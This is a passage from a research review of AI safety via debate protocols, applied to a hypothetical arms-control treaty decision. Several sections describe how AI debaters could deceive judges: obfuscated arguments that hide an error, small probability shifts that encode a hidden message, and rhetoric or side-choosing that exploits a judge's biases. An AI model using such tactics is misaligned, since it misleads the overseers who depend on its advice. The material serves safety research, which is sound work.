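Kovařík and Carey add that in some real debates the first speaker might gain instead, by framing the question for the judge. The argument about 70 and 40 percent holds whichever speaker gains, because it depends only on the difference between the two verdicts.

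A comparison of speaking orders should use final verdicts, because early differences may not last. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tried all six speaking orders for a neutral, a Republican and a Democratic AI agent. The order shifted the agents' attitudes on abortion, climate change and gun violence early in the debate, but by the concluding remarks the attitudes tended to be the same whatever the order. Everything else should stay fixed, as in *When Order Matters* (2026), which compares mirrored speaking orders among AI agents with the same models, questions and rules. This is easy with an AI judge, but a human panel cannot hear the same debate afresh. A government would therefore need several panels for each order to separate the effect of the order from differences between people.

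### Judges who ask what they have not been shown

The judge in feature debate does not consider why Bob mentioned only the chip order. Economists have long studied a more suspicious judge in persuasion games, which are models where interested parties can withhold evidence but cannot forge it.

Suppose Alice holds an inspector's report that scores B's past compliance from 1 to 10, and she wants the panel to think the score is high. If the panel assumed that a withheld report was average, she would show any score of 6 or more and hide the rest. A panel that realised this would assume that a hidden report scored about 3, so Alice would do better to show a 4 or a 5 as well. The same reasoning repeats until she gains by showing every score except 1. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) credits Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981) with this classic result, that scepticism about withheld evidence forces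 full disclosure.

The result holds only if the panel knows that the report exists, that Alice has it, which way she wants the decision to go, and that she had time to present it. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) found that a sophisticated decision-maker who knows the subject and the parties' preferences well may not need competing advocates. For a decision-maker without these advantages, competition is not generally enough to bring out all the relevant information, though it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

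AI debaters have completely opposed interests by design, and long feature debates bring a naive judge to the right answer. In a short debate, opposed interests are not enough, because Alice runs out of turns before she can reveal all her facts, and the panel would be wrong to count her silence against her. The panel learns more from a debater who has turns to spare. When Bob uses his fourth turn to say something irrelevant, a sceptical panel can infer that he has no evidence left, while a naive judge learns nothing.

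Scepticism also fails when neither debater has the evidence. Only B knows whether it has undeclared sites, so if Alice cannot show that there are none, it is because B keeps this secret, not because she is hiding something.

A judge can sometimes find out how much evidence each side has without hearing all of it. In an example from *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025), a politician asks two economists whether rises in the minimum wage have gone with higher or lower productivity. One economist has 32 supporting examples and the other has 8, but the politician has time to check only four from each. Both can supply four, so the politician can't tell from that alone who has more. So the politician announces an arbitrary preference beforehand, such as for countries with seven letters in their names. The economist with more examples is more likely to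 have some that fit.

Heckett and Conitzer show that such rules can be very accurate when one side has far more examples to choose from. If the politician publishes a random ranking of every possible set of four examples, and the higher-ranked set wins, the economist with 8 examples wins only about once in 500 debates, because that economist can form 70 sets and the other can form 35,960. In general, though, even deciding whether a perfect rule exists is computationally hard.

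A government could use this method to compare historical precedents, which are numerous and can be treated as roughly equal in weight. It would not help with the seven facts about B. Ranking them at random would give the side with three facts a 43 percent chance of winning, and would ignore that the chip order has twelve times the weight of the late appointment.

### Advocates or an impartial inquiry

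Instead of using debaters, a government could have its own staff examine a sample of the evidence. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, compare the two approaches in courts. In their model, an adversarial court bases its estimate on the difference between the most favourable evidence from each side, much as in a one-round feature debate. An idealised investigating judge takes the average of a sample. They find that neither approach is better in all cases.

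The treaty example suggests why. An investigator who drew two of the seven facts at random and multiplied their total weight by 7/2 would get the right log-odds on average. But drawing the chip order and the general's speech would put the probability of compliance below 1 percent, and drawing the two strongest facts for compliance would put it above 99 percent. The one-round debate always gives 45 percent, which is off by 1.6 in log-odds, while both of these samples are off by more than 4.

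Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, finds that in his model advocates produce better decisions than an arbitrator investigating alone, even if the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the two parties. The advantage comes from the burden of proof, the rule that determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. In the treaty case, an inspected site that kept to the cap should have meter records to prove it, while a hidden site may leave few traces. If the dispute is about an inspected site and neither debater produces records, the panel should lean towards finding a breach, because compliance would have been easy to prove. If it is about hidden sites, the same lack of evidence is a much weaker reason to find one. An AI debate could use such a rule, but it must be written by someone who understands what evidence each side could be expected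 to have, preferably before the debaters know which side they will argue.

### Correct verdicts from an adviser with an agenda

Even if the debate is long enough, the panel is suitably sceptical, and the verdict is right, the debaters have still chosen which truths the panel heard. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies what a debater can do with this freedom. It distinguishes the task objective, winning, from a latent objective, which is anything else the debater wants to achieve through the debate. In its example, the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe and many facts would prove it, so a debater who wants the judge to blame the damage on neglected maintenance can win with facts that suggest neglect.

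Holland and colleagues prove a version of this for the doubly-efficient protocol, in which Alice reports a probability at each step and Bob may challenge it. Alice raises every report slightly if some hidden fact is true and lowers every one slightly if it is false. Each shift is too small for Bob to distinguish from sampling error, and her chance of winning changes by less than two percentage points. The shifts add up over a long debate, so the information the transcript contains about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to the number of steps times the square of the shift, until there is nothing more to reveal.

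The proof shows that a transcript can contain a hidden message even when the verdict is correct and the reports are accurate, but it guarantees only a slow effect. Even for the most stable computations it covers, the shift must be smaller than one part in 2,400, so the guaranteed disclosure becomes substantial only after something like millions of steps. The theorem also measures the information in the transcript, not whether anyone's beliefs change. In an ordinary debate, a debater could choose which facts to present instead of adjusting decimals, which would be cruder but probably faster.

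A leader who takes advice from such a system cannot detect bias in the debaters' choice of facts by checking its verdicts. Suppose a company that also sells satellite images trained both debaters, and both picked up a preference for its products. Alice argues, correctly, that A should sign, but every fact she uses shows how much commercial satellites can see. Bob gains nothing by pointing this out, because the game rewards him only for changing the verdict. A signs a good treaty, and its officials come away convinced they should spend next year's monitoring budget on satellites, though nobody debated that question.

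Kovařík and Carey suggest holding a separate debate about whether a debater has argued fairly, but warn that it could be harder to judge than the original question. Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob challenge the average of Alice's recent reports as well as any single one. Random errors mostly cancel out in an average, while a steady shift remains, so averaging over more reports reveals a smaller shift but gives the judge more work. This works because the protocol defines a correct probability for each report, but there is no such standard for how often an honest adviser should mention satellites.

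## Arguments whose error nobody can locate

In the debate about counting primes, Bob wins because he always knows which half of Alice's count is wrong. Experiments with people showed that a dishonest debater can often argue in a way that keeps the opponent from knowing where the error is. In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI looked for rules that would let non-experts get correct answers from experts (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, *Writeup*). In 2020, *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, reported a problem that none of the team's rules had solved.

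### Debates between people

The debaters argued about physics problems that have clear answers but confuse most people. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The team first used online workers as judges, but many paid little attention or reasoned poorly. It then accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. These judges could follow an argument, but the debate problems were still hard for them.

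Dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered away from their weak points. Barnes and Christiano therefore gave the debates a fixed structure. Debaters stated claims, objected to each other's claims, and spent the next round on one disputed claim. A dishonest debater could still make claims that were each true but misleading together. So each round also included the question of which answer was better given everything said in that round, and the honest debater could choose to dispute that instead of a single claim.

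Judges also began deciding which of two answers to a question was better, instead of ruling on whether a statement was true. A statement like "The King of France is bald" is hard to call true or false, since France has no king.

Barnes and Christiano added cross-examination to stop debaters from changing what their words meant. The organisers save a copy of an AI debater when it makes a statement. The opponent can later question that copy, which does not know how the debate has gone since. In the human version, a teammate who had read only the earlier part of the debate could answer instead. In the treaty debate, Bob could ask whether an unregistered test run counts as a "serious breach", and the saved copy of Alice would have to answer without knowing which meaning will suit her later.

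The debates needed a separate rule for stated probabilities. If a claim has a 98 percent chance of being true and Alice says 99.99 percent, she will look more accurate than an honest opponent 98 times out of 100. Barnes and Christiano therefore scored debaters on the probability they gave to the answer that turned out to be right, using a rule under which the honest figure earns the best score on average.

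### How to hide an error from both debaters

Dishonest debaters could still use obfuscated arguments under these rules. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but the argument has so many steps, and so few bad ones, that neither can find the error. In Barnes and Christiano's simplest example, the question is whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two secret primes, has any prime factors.

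1. The honest debater says yes. A fast test shows that the number is not prime, and the debater gives a proof of the test in two parts: a certain lemma is true, and the lemma implies that the test works.
2. The dishonest debater says no and picks a number X. They claim that no prime factor is smaller than X, and that none is larger. They choose X so that the two claims look equally likely.
3. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but not which. Anyone who could always tell would be able to factor the number, and much encryption relies on that being too hard.
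4. Whichever claim the honest debater disputes, the dishonest debater splits it again. The debate ends on a narrow range of numbers that almost certainly contains no factor, so the judge finds nothing wrong.

Barnes and Christiano do not expect this example to defeat debate, because the honest debater could explain that mistakes in a short proof are much easier to find than factors. But as far as they could tell, for every physics problem they studied, they could build arguments without such an obvious giveaway.

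They also give a general recipe for defending a false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "A implies F". If A is true, the second assertion is false, because a true statement cannot imply a false one. If A is false, the first assertion is false, but the second is true because in formal logic a false statement implies anything. The debater can then split each assertion in the same way, using another uncertain statement. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, and exactly one is false. A judge who checks 50 at random has about a 5 percent chance of finding it.

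### Why "there must be an error somewhere" does not help

The honest debater would naturally reply that the argument must contain an error, since its conclusion is false. But the dishonest debater can say the same about a long and sound argument. In the RSA example, the dishonest debater would say that either the lemma or the step after it must be wrong, but that they can't tell which.

A judge who accepts this reply will reject sound arguments merely because they are long, but will accept obfuscated ones if they ignore it. Checking a few steps rarely distinguishes the two, because almost every step in an obfuscated argument is correct.

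A strategic argument can be weak even when each of its steps is very likely. Suppose Alice argues that state B will comply with the treaty because of a chain of twenty events: its leader backs the cap, the security council agrees, the ministry issues the order, the laboratories obey it, and so on. Each event is 97 percent likely, the events are independent, and B complies only if all of them happen. The chance of compliance is then 0.97 to the twentieth power, or about 54 percent. Yet a panel that checks the steps one by one will find each very likely and may conclude that B is almost certain to comply.

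Bob cannot name a step that will fail. He can ask the panel to multiply the probabilities, which is a better reply than the honest debater had in the RSA example. But Alice can answer that each step is 99.5 percent likely, which would make the whole chain about 90 percent likely. To choose between 54 and 90 percent for the chain, the panel would have to tell 97 percent from 99.5 percent on questions such as whether a ministry will pass on an order. Barnes and Christiano ran into the same difficulty in physics. In two of their honest arguments, the debaters' figures for a final question never differed by more than about four percentage points, and the judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure to favour the honest side, which they thought was probably unreasonable to ask.

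The honest debater could avoid this problem if the judge had reason to believe that any error would have been found. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests letting the opponent set a related problem with a planted answer. Bob could multiply two primes of his own and ask Alice to factor the product. If she can't, the judge can't conclude anything from her failure to find a factor of RSA-2048. The post gives examples where this works and others where it fails. For the treaty, Bob might give Alice the records of an old agreement, with the names removed, and ask her to find the breach that later came to light. That would test whether she can find breaches of that kind, but not whether B has left similar traces.

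### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Alice, the prover, breaks the claim into parts, and Bob, the estimator, only has to assign a probability to each part.

1. Alice answers the main question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. Alice receives a small payment, which is larger on average the more likely Bob thinks her answer is.
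2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into a few sub-claims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims. He can therefore say that each of ten sub-claims is 90 percent likely, but that exactly one of them is false.
4. A random draw from Bob's new probabilities shows what they imply for the claim Alice has just split. If they conflict with his earlier figure in the direction she named, she gains points on average, in proportion to the gap. If they conflict in the other direction, she loses points.
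5. Alice picks one sub-claim, and the debate repeats steps 2 to 4 on it with higher stakes.
6. In the last round, the human judge answers the remaining small claim, and Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's figure was from that answer.

In steps 2 to 6, Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Suppose Alice has split a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each part a 90 percent chance of being true. Alice picks a part and says Bob's figure is too low. If the judge then settles whether that part is true, Alice gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, which averages zero. Alice can expect to gain only if she knows something that Bob's figures don't reflect, and an obfuscated argument leaves her without that knowledge.

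Now suppose all ten parts are true and an honest Alice knows it, but Bob gives the same figures. He is lying outright about the main claim, but his figure for each part is only ten points off. Alice will catch him, but the error she exposes will be only a tenth the size of his lie. The stakes must therefore rise at least tenfold each round to deter the lie. Over several rounds, this leaves a very small difference between the rewards for honest and dishonest answers, so training needs far more debates.

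### The stability condition and what it buys

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this weakness with a number, ρ (rho). An argument is ρ-stable if, for every small probability ε, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong when each sub-claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. This must hold however the errors are related.

Suppose an argument concludes that most studies find a drug works, because 400 of 600 do. Bob would have to overturn 100 of those 400 to remove the majority. If he spreads his doubt evenly, he must give each of them a 25 percent chance of being wrong to make the conclusion certainly wrong, so ρ is 4. In the ten-part example above, where every part must be true, ρ is 10.

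The protocol has two guarantees. If Alice knows the right answer to every sub-claim and her argument is stable enough, she can get at least a certain minimum reward against any opponent. If she is dishonest, some version of Bob with not much more computing power can limit her average reward to roughly that minimum times the share of questions she answers correctly. This second guarantee doesn't require stability, so an unstable argument can make Alice lose when she deserves to win, but it won't help her gain by lying.

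Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that both hold on average over many questions, not in each debate. They also assume that Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob then finds a good response (a Stackelberg equilibrium). Their original proof defined stability incorrectly, and the July 2026 version corrects this.

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a plain-language account written before the correction, gives the example of an argument in which 90 percent confidence in each sub-claim should produce 95 percent confidence in the conclusion. The corrected condition allows the sub-claims to fail together. If there is a 10 percent chance that they all fail, no argument based on them can guarantee more than 90 percent confidence in the conclusion.

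Beth Barnes commented on the post that the protocol does not solve the examples in her 2020 report, because arguments in which errors can accumulate do not meet the condition. She conceded that the honest debaters in her experiments might have found more stable arguments if they had relied more on independent evidence. Irving added that Bob must also know what Alice knows. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, she may be able to steer the debate through arguments that Bob cannot follow.

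There is also little evidence yet that AI systems can learn to play this way. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small Llama models, with at most 8 billion parameters, as prover and estimator on reading-comprehension questions. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent, and the prover's sub-claims drifted away from the claims they were supposed to support. Because the models were small, the result shows little about stronger systems. Guan and Hou also did not test obfuscated arguments, and they do not regard the result as a refutation of the theory.

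### Honesty as the best policy on each question

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* introduces a simpler protocol for the same kinds of problem. Its key quantity is fractional block sensitivity, which equals ρ. Each sub-claim is given a weight, so that any set of errors that would reverse the conclusion weighs at least 1 in total. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight of all the sub-claims that meets this condition. In the drug studies, any 100 of the 400 favourable results must together weigh at least 1, so each weighs 1/100 and the total is 4.

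1. Alice answers the question, splits it into sub-claims and answers each of them. A rule that everyone accepted beforehand, such as "the majority decides", must turn her smaller answers into her main one.
2. Bob calculates the sensitivity. If it is above an agreed limit, Alice loses at once.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with heavier ones more likely, and the debate continues on it.
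4. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge answers the last sub-claim. Alice wins if her answer matches.

Bob can catch Alice in an error without knowing where it is. If her main answer is wrong, her errors must have a total weight of at least 1, so with a sensitivity of 4 Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking a false sub-claim. After three rounds he still has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching her, and repeating the debate about 190 times raises this to 95 percent. Checking every final question instead would take almost a million answers if each claim has 99 parts.

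Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the opponent does. This removes two limits of prover-estimator debate, the averaging over questions and the assumption that Bob adapts to a strategy Alice has already fixed. The new protocol still requires the stability condition, and an honest Alice must still be able to answer every sub-claim.

### Which strategic arguments are stable

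Neither paper applies the condition to forecasts about an adversary. Applying the definition to the treaty case gives these scores:

| Argument | What would overturn it | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| B will comply because all twenty steps will happen | One false step | 20 |
| B will not comply because step seven will fail | An error about step seven | 1 |
| A will detect a hidden site by satellite, power use or informants, any of which is enough | Errors about all three | 1 |
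| Most of B's 600 chip shipments went to declared sites, since 400 did | Errors about 100 of the 400 | 4 |
| The seven facts from the earlier debate make compliance more likely than not | Errors about two of the main facts for compliance | 2 |
| The same seven facts make compliance at least 80 percent likely | An error about any of the four facts for compliance | 4 |

With a limit of 4, Alice loses as soon as she presents the causal chain, even if every step is true. She could divide it into four groups of five steps, which would give sensitivities of 4 and 5 and pass with a limit of 5. But if one step is false, Bob has a one-in-four chance of picking the right group and then a one-in-five chance of picking the right step. His overall chance is still one in twenty, so the panel might as well check every step.

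A debater who knows which step will fail can deny the chain much more easily. Arguments about an adversary are therefore not all unstable, but the condition favours the side that can point to a single obstacle over the side that needs every step to succeed. The side pointing to an obstacle will sometimes be wrong, for example when B has worked hard to make every step reliable.

Alice can do better by replacing the chain with several separate reasons to expect compliance. Brown-Cohen and Irving report a proof that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent evidence supports the small claims the judge rules on. They leave open how often such evidence exists and whether a human judge can tell that it is independent. Judging independence is a serious difficulty in intelligence work, because reports from three agencies may all come from one informant. The shipment records suit the new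 protocol best, because the panel can check a few of them and the rule for combining them is obvious.

The seven facts score well only because the panel has already agreed how much weight to give each one. Governments rarely agree on this, and a debate about the weights may be no more stable than the chain. Barnes and Christiano similarly believed that for many important decisions, nobody could give a justification short or robust enough to verify in this way.

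A stable argument also inherits the uncertainty of its parts. If each sub-claim has a 3 percent chance of being wrong, an argument with a sensitivity of 4 has at most a 12 percent chance of being wrong. The limit for the twenty-step chain is 60 percent, and the actual chance is 46 percent if the steps are independent. This uncertainty remains even after the panel has read every step.

### Errors that are hard to find and facts that nobody has

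The factors of RSA-2048 are fixed by the number itself, and a debater with enough computing power could find them. Some strategic questions are similar. Suppose Alice claims that B cannot move chips between its declared sites fast enough to avoid the inspectors. The panel has the road maps and the inspection timetable, which determine whether there is a gap, but finding one may take an enormous search. The new protocols prevent Alice from winning with a false claim of this kind merely because the search is too hard for Bob.

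More computing power does not help with an undeclared site that has left no trace, or with a decision that B's leader has yet to make. This matters because the proofs assume that an honest Alice knows the right answer to every sub-claim. If she doesn't, the proofs don't guarantee that she wins, even if B will in fact comply and her argument is stable.

Under prover-estimator debate, Bob can then assign a middling probability to B complying, and Alice cannot reliably show that it is too high or too low. That result is reasonable if the panel reads it as "nobody can tell". Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe rejecting an argument as erring on the side of safety, which makes sense when someone can withhold a reward or hold back an AI system's plan. But if A rejects the argument for signing, it refuses the treaty, and B may respond by racing ahead.

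If the panel answers a question about B's intentions anyway, its answer counts as correct in the proofs. Alice can then meet the proofs' requirement by predicting the panel's answer, even if she knows nothing about B.

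## How debaters can exploit a judge's errors and beliefs

If Alice can predict how the panel will answer a question, she can also predict when it will answer wrongly. A systematic judge error is a mistake a judge makes predictably, such as treating every hostile speech as proof of a hostile plan. Judge hacking means winning by exploiting such errors instead of by being right.

Most of the protocols described so far offer little protection against this kind of exploitation, because they have the judge answer the last question and treat that answer as correct. Asking many raters the same question tends to cancel out random mistakes, but not mistakes that all the raters share. Buhl and colleagues list systematic human error among the open problems in designing debate protocols.

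### A judge who is wrong in unknown places

In 2025, Geoffrey Irving proposed a debate rule for judges of this kind. Ideally, the questions in M, the written instructions in the doubly-efficient protocol, would be such that no systematic error could make the result unsafe, but Irving thought this was a demanding requirement. He assumed instead that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, ε (epsilon), and that nobody knows which ones. He hoped designers could deal with known errors by other means.

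In this version, Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob tries to defeat it. Bob also gets an extra power:

1. Bob picks out a set of questions on which he will not accept the judge's answers.
2. Whenever the debate puts one of those questions to the judge, Bob can replace the answer with any answer he likes.
3. The set may contain at most a fraction ε of all questions.

Bob will use this power wherever it helps him, whether or not the judge was right. Alice therefore cannot win with an argument that depends on only a few answers, because Bob would change them. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, she can win exactly when she has an argument that survives errors on any fraction ε of the questions.

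Alice argued earlier that most of B's 600 chip shipments went to declared sites, since 400 did. If ε is 5 percent of those 600 questions, Bob can change 30 answers. That still leaves a majority of 370, so Alice wins. If she instead argues that B will comply because its leaders intend to keep the cap, Bob can defeat her argument by changing one answer, the one about their intentions.

Bob's set is far too large to write out, so Irving suggests using a saved copy of Bob, called Cliff. Whenever a question reaches the judge, the organisers ask Cliff whether to reject the answer, and they reset Cliff to the same saved state each time. They also test Cliff on sample questions to check that it doesn't reject too many answers. But Cliff must work out which answers to reject before the debate begins, which could be very hard.

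### Which questions count towards the fraction

A low error rate on ordinary questions does not guarantee safety, because the judge may face different questions in a debate. Irving distinguishes the questions that people normally receive from those that reach the judge once debaters have trained to play well. Suppose A's officials answer 100,000 questions in an ordinary year and get 99 percent right. Trained debaters could steer almost every debate towards the other 1 percent, and the officials would then be wrong most of the time.

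Wei Dai used the halting problem to illustrate a difficulty for Alice. The problem is to determine whether a given program will ever stop running, and no method can do this for every program. Dai imagined a judge who could, and a debate about one program whose behavior Alice cannot prove for herself. The questions relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of the questions about all possible programs. If Bob may choose which answers to change after seeing what the debate is about, he can change every relevant one, and Alice has little chance. Dai was not sure how relevant the example was to real debates.

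The treaty debate has the same problem. One percent of 100,000 questions is 1,000, so Bob could change the answers about all 600 shipments and still have 400 changes left for questions about B's leaders, generals and power stations. That would defeat any argument for the treaty. If ε covers only the questions in treaty debates, Bob's power to change answers is more reasonable, but the designers must then assume that the panel is right about nearly all the questions skilled debaters choose to put to it. Irving notes that designers can see which questions trained debaters bring to the judge, but they must still assume that the judge answers them correctly.

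As in prover-estimator debate, Alice's failure to show that A should sign does not show that refusing is safe. The panel could hold another debate in which Alice argues for refusing, but she may fail there too, and A will still have to choose.

### Measuring the error rate without an answer key

Irving wanted assumptions about human judges that experiments could verify. Dai objected that he could not see how an experiment would measure ε, since many of the questions people would ask the judge have no ground-truth answers to compare with.

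Irving replied that designers could get some idea of ε by comparing the judge's answers with more accurate ones, provided they know which questions to sample. People can sometimes get more accurate answers by spending more, for example on larger teams with more expertise and time. He also suggested that designers could raise ε until debate stopped making progress on the task, such as AI safety research, and then lower it a little. He conceded that this second option "isn't amazing".

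The comparison works for parts of the treaty debate. If one analyst sees a cooling plant in a satellite image and ten specialists with a month to study it see a greenhouse, the analyst is probably wrong. Specialists can also check how an official reads a clause of the treaty. The comparison works less well for the intentions of B's leaders, because a larger team has more time to think but may have no more evidence. If the team agrees with the panel, the measured error is zero, even if B has deceived both. A six-month review also comes too late to correct a judge who must decide this week, although a government could run such reviews in advance on similar questions.

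More time can also make judges more confident in a wrong answer. For *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) recruited 106 freelancers to assess answers from GPT-4 to questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. After researching the questions online, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones. This shows that extra research by itself doesn't give judges a standard to measure answers against. It doesn't refute Irving's reply, because the participants were not specialists and did not see multi-turn debates.

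Setting ε by usefulness is harder to defend for strategic advice than for research. Researchers can often tell that a project has stalled, and sometimes that a result works. A government that raised ε would notice when debates stopped recommending anything, but it would not know whether the lost recommendations were good. It would also be tempted to lower ε until the debate supported the policy it already preferred.

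UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* suggests other ways to reduce judges' errors, including pooling several people's judgements, giving more weight to confident or well-calibrated judges, and letting judges discuss a question before they answer. The agenda assumes that an AI system's output has some quality that is knowable in theory, even if people cannot see it immediately. That assumption may not hold for a question about what B would have done after a refusal.

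Even in subjects with known answers, a judge's accuracy alone does not reveal judge hacking. A judge may do worse on hard questions because they are hard, or because dishonest debaters gain an advantage on them. To help researchers tell these causes apart, *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides solutions to problems in subjects such as medicine, mathematics and programming, with experts' notes on where the flawed ones go wrong. Researchers can use the notes to check whether a debater exposed a real flaw or persuaded the judge of an imaginary one. Experts could write similar notes for a debate about meter readings, but not for one about whether B's leader will keep his word.

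### Rhetoric that moves human judges

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that gives some idea of how easily a debater can exploit people's errors. An AI system wrote 68 debates about four detective stories with known culprits. One debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both had the same evidence and were not allowed to invent facts. In 64 of the debates, one side used a rhetorical technique aimed at a known human bias, and that side was right in half of them.

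After exclusions, 369 people each read one debate and chose the suspect they thought was guilty, with a small bonus for a correct answer. The techniques shifted their choices towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). This shift is relative to a neutral midpoint, so a suspect's chance of being picked differed by about 17 points depending on which side used the technique.

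| Technique | Bias it targets | Shift in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Clinging to the first information received | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | Overlooking bad logic, such as a false dilemma | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Taking technical language for expertise | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | Taking length for quality | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |

No single technique had a statistically significant effect, and the study found no evidence that the four techniques differ in strength. It supports the claim that such rhetoric can influence judges, but doesn't show which techniques to worry about.

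Liu and colleagues also screened the debates in advance with six AI models as judges. They kept a debate only if the technique had moved at least one model towards the manipulated side and none away from it. The 8.6 points therefore overstate the effect of arbitrary jargon or padding. They may be a better estimate of the effect trained debaters would have, because training also selects for techniques that have moved a judge before.

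A more important limit is that Liu and colleagues added a technique to one side's speeches but left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent never pointed out the false dilemma or asked what the jargon meant. In a real debate, Bob could do both. The experiment shows that merely presenting an opposing argument does not cancel the effect of rhetoric, but it did not test whether responding to the rhetoric would.

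Exposing a technique may help. Participants who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the others. But only 30 percent identified it, and they answered after giving their verdict, so they may have noticed the rhetoric because they already disagreed with the conclusion.

Human judges were right 63 percent of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41 percent of the time when that debater spoke second. The AI judge in the earlier experiment with subjective questions favored the second speaker. A government therefore can't assume that tests with an AI judge will show which speaking position has an advantage with human judges. But the human result comes from four stories, and in each story the same side always spoke first, so some of the 22-point difference may come from the stories themselves.

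### Debaters who pick the side the judge seems to prefer

Besides using rhetoric, a debater who can choose its position can pick one that the judge already likes. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* tested whether AI models would do this on subjective questions.

The experimenters asked each model for its own view several times, rephrasing the question to see whether the view was stable. They then described a judge who would probably disagree with the model, and asked the model which side it wanted to defend. For instance, when a model favored doing one's duty over taking revenge, they described a vindictive judge who approved of vigilante justice. The models often switched to the side that suited the judge, but they rarely switched when they had no description of the judge.

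The experiment doesn't show that switching works, because the AI judge was told to be objective and did not play the character that the debaters had read about. With this judge, the models won more often when they defended their original views, although a separate AI evaluator rated their arguments against those views as clearer and more relevant. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

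The judge also chose the same side in about 85 percent of the debates on a given question, whichever models were debating. The experimenters take this as a sign that the judge's prior beliefs played a large part. But some sides may have had better arguments, and without ground truth nobody can tell which explanation is right.

Switching matters most when debaters can choose their answers, as in the original proposal. If both know that the judge distrusts B, both may answer that A should refuse. The judge then sees two capable systems agree, with no debate. Assigning opposite sides prevents this, but the debaters can still tailor their arguments to the judge.

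### Persuasion without an opponent

AI systems can now persuade people better than skilled human debaters can, at least in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again.

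The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters who had each reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the policies, had paid time to prepare, and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The debaters moved people's ratings by 8.3 points compared with a chat about an unrelated subject, and AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more. In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and an AI system raised it by 21.3 pence.

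Speed and volume seem to explain most of the AI systems' advantage over human debaters. The AI systems wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people felt it had made things up.

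In a debate, Bob can write as fast as Alice and has an incentive to expose her false claims, so the volume of her writing might give her no advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test this, because their conversations had no opponent. They also measured changes of opinion on policies, where moving towards the persuader's view isn't necessarily a mistake. Their results therefore do not show that AI debaters would mislead a judge more often than help.

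They do show that a judge is unlikely to spot false claims without help, so the judge's accuracy depends heavily on Bob. If Alice makes 37 claims, the average for an unrestricted AI system in these conversations, Bob must find the false ones and explain what is wrong with them, which can take longer than making the claims. The original proposal's limit on statement length could prevent Alice from overwhelming him, but it would also reduce the evidence each side can present.

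Judges of a debate know that both sides want to persuade them, which people in an ordinary conversation may not know. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's intention to persuade made it less persuasive, even though most of its claims were accurate. A similar warning could make judges more careful, but if it makes them equally suspicious of both debaters, it does not help them tell which one is right.

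The AI systems' average effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. This does little to help a government that has signed or refused the treaty in the meantime.

### Juries whose members make different mistakes

One proposed defence against judge hacking is to use a jury of people or AI systems with different weaknesses, so that a debater who has learned to exploit one judge's error gains only one vote if the other judges do not share it. Liu and colleagues cite *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) on both the benefits and the vulnerabilities of juries.

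If each of nine jurors is wrong on 20 percent of questions and their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong on only about 2 percent. If the jurors are all wrong about the same questions, the majority will be wrong on 20 percent, however many jurors there are.

Most juries fall somewhere in between. *SLMJury* (2026) gives a formula for how much the jury's error varies, which in simplified notation is:

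variance = *e*(1 − *e*) × [1 + (*K* − 1)*r*] / *K*

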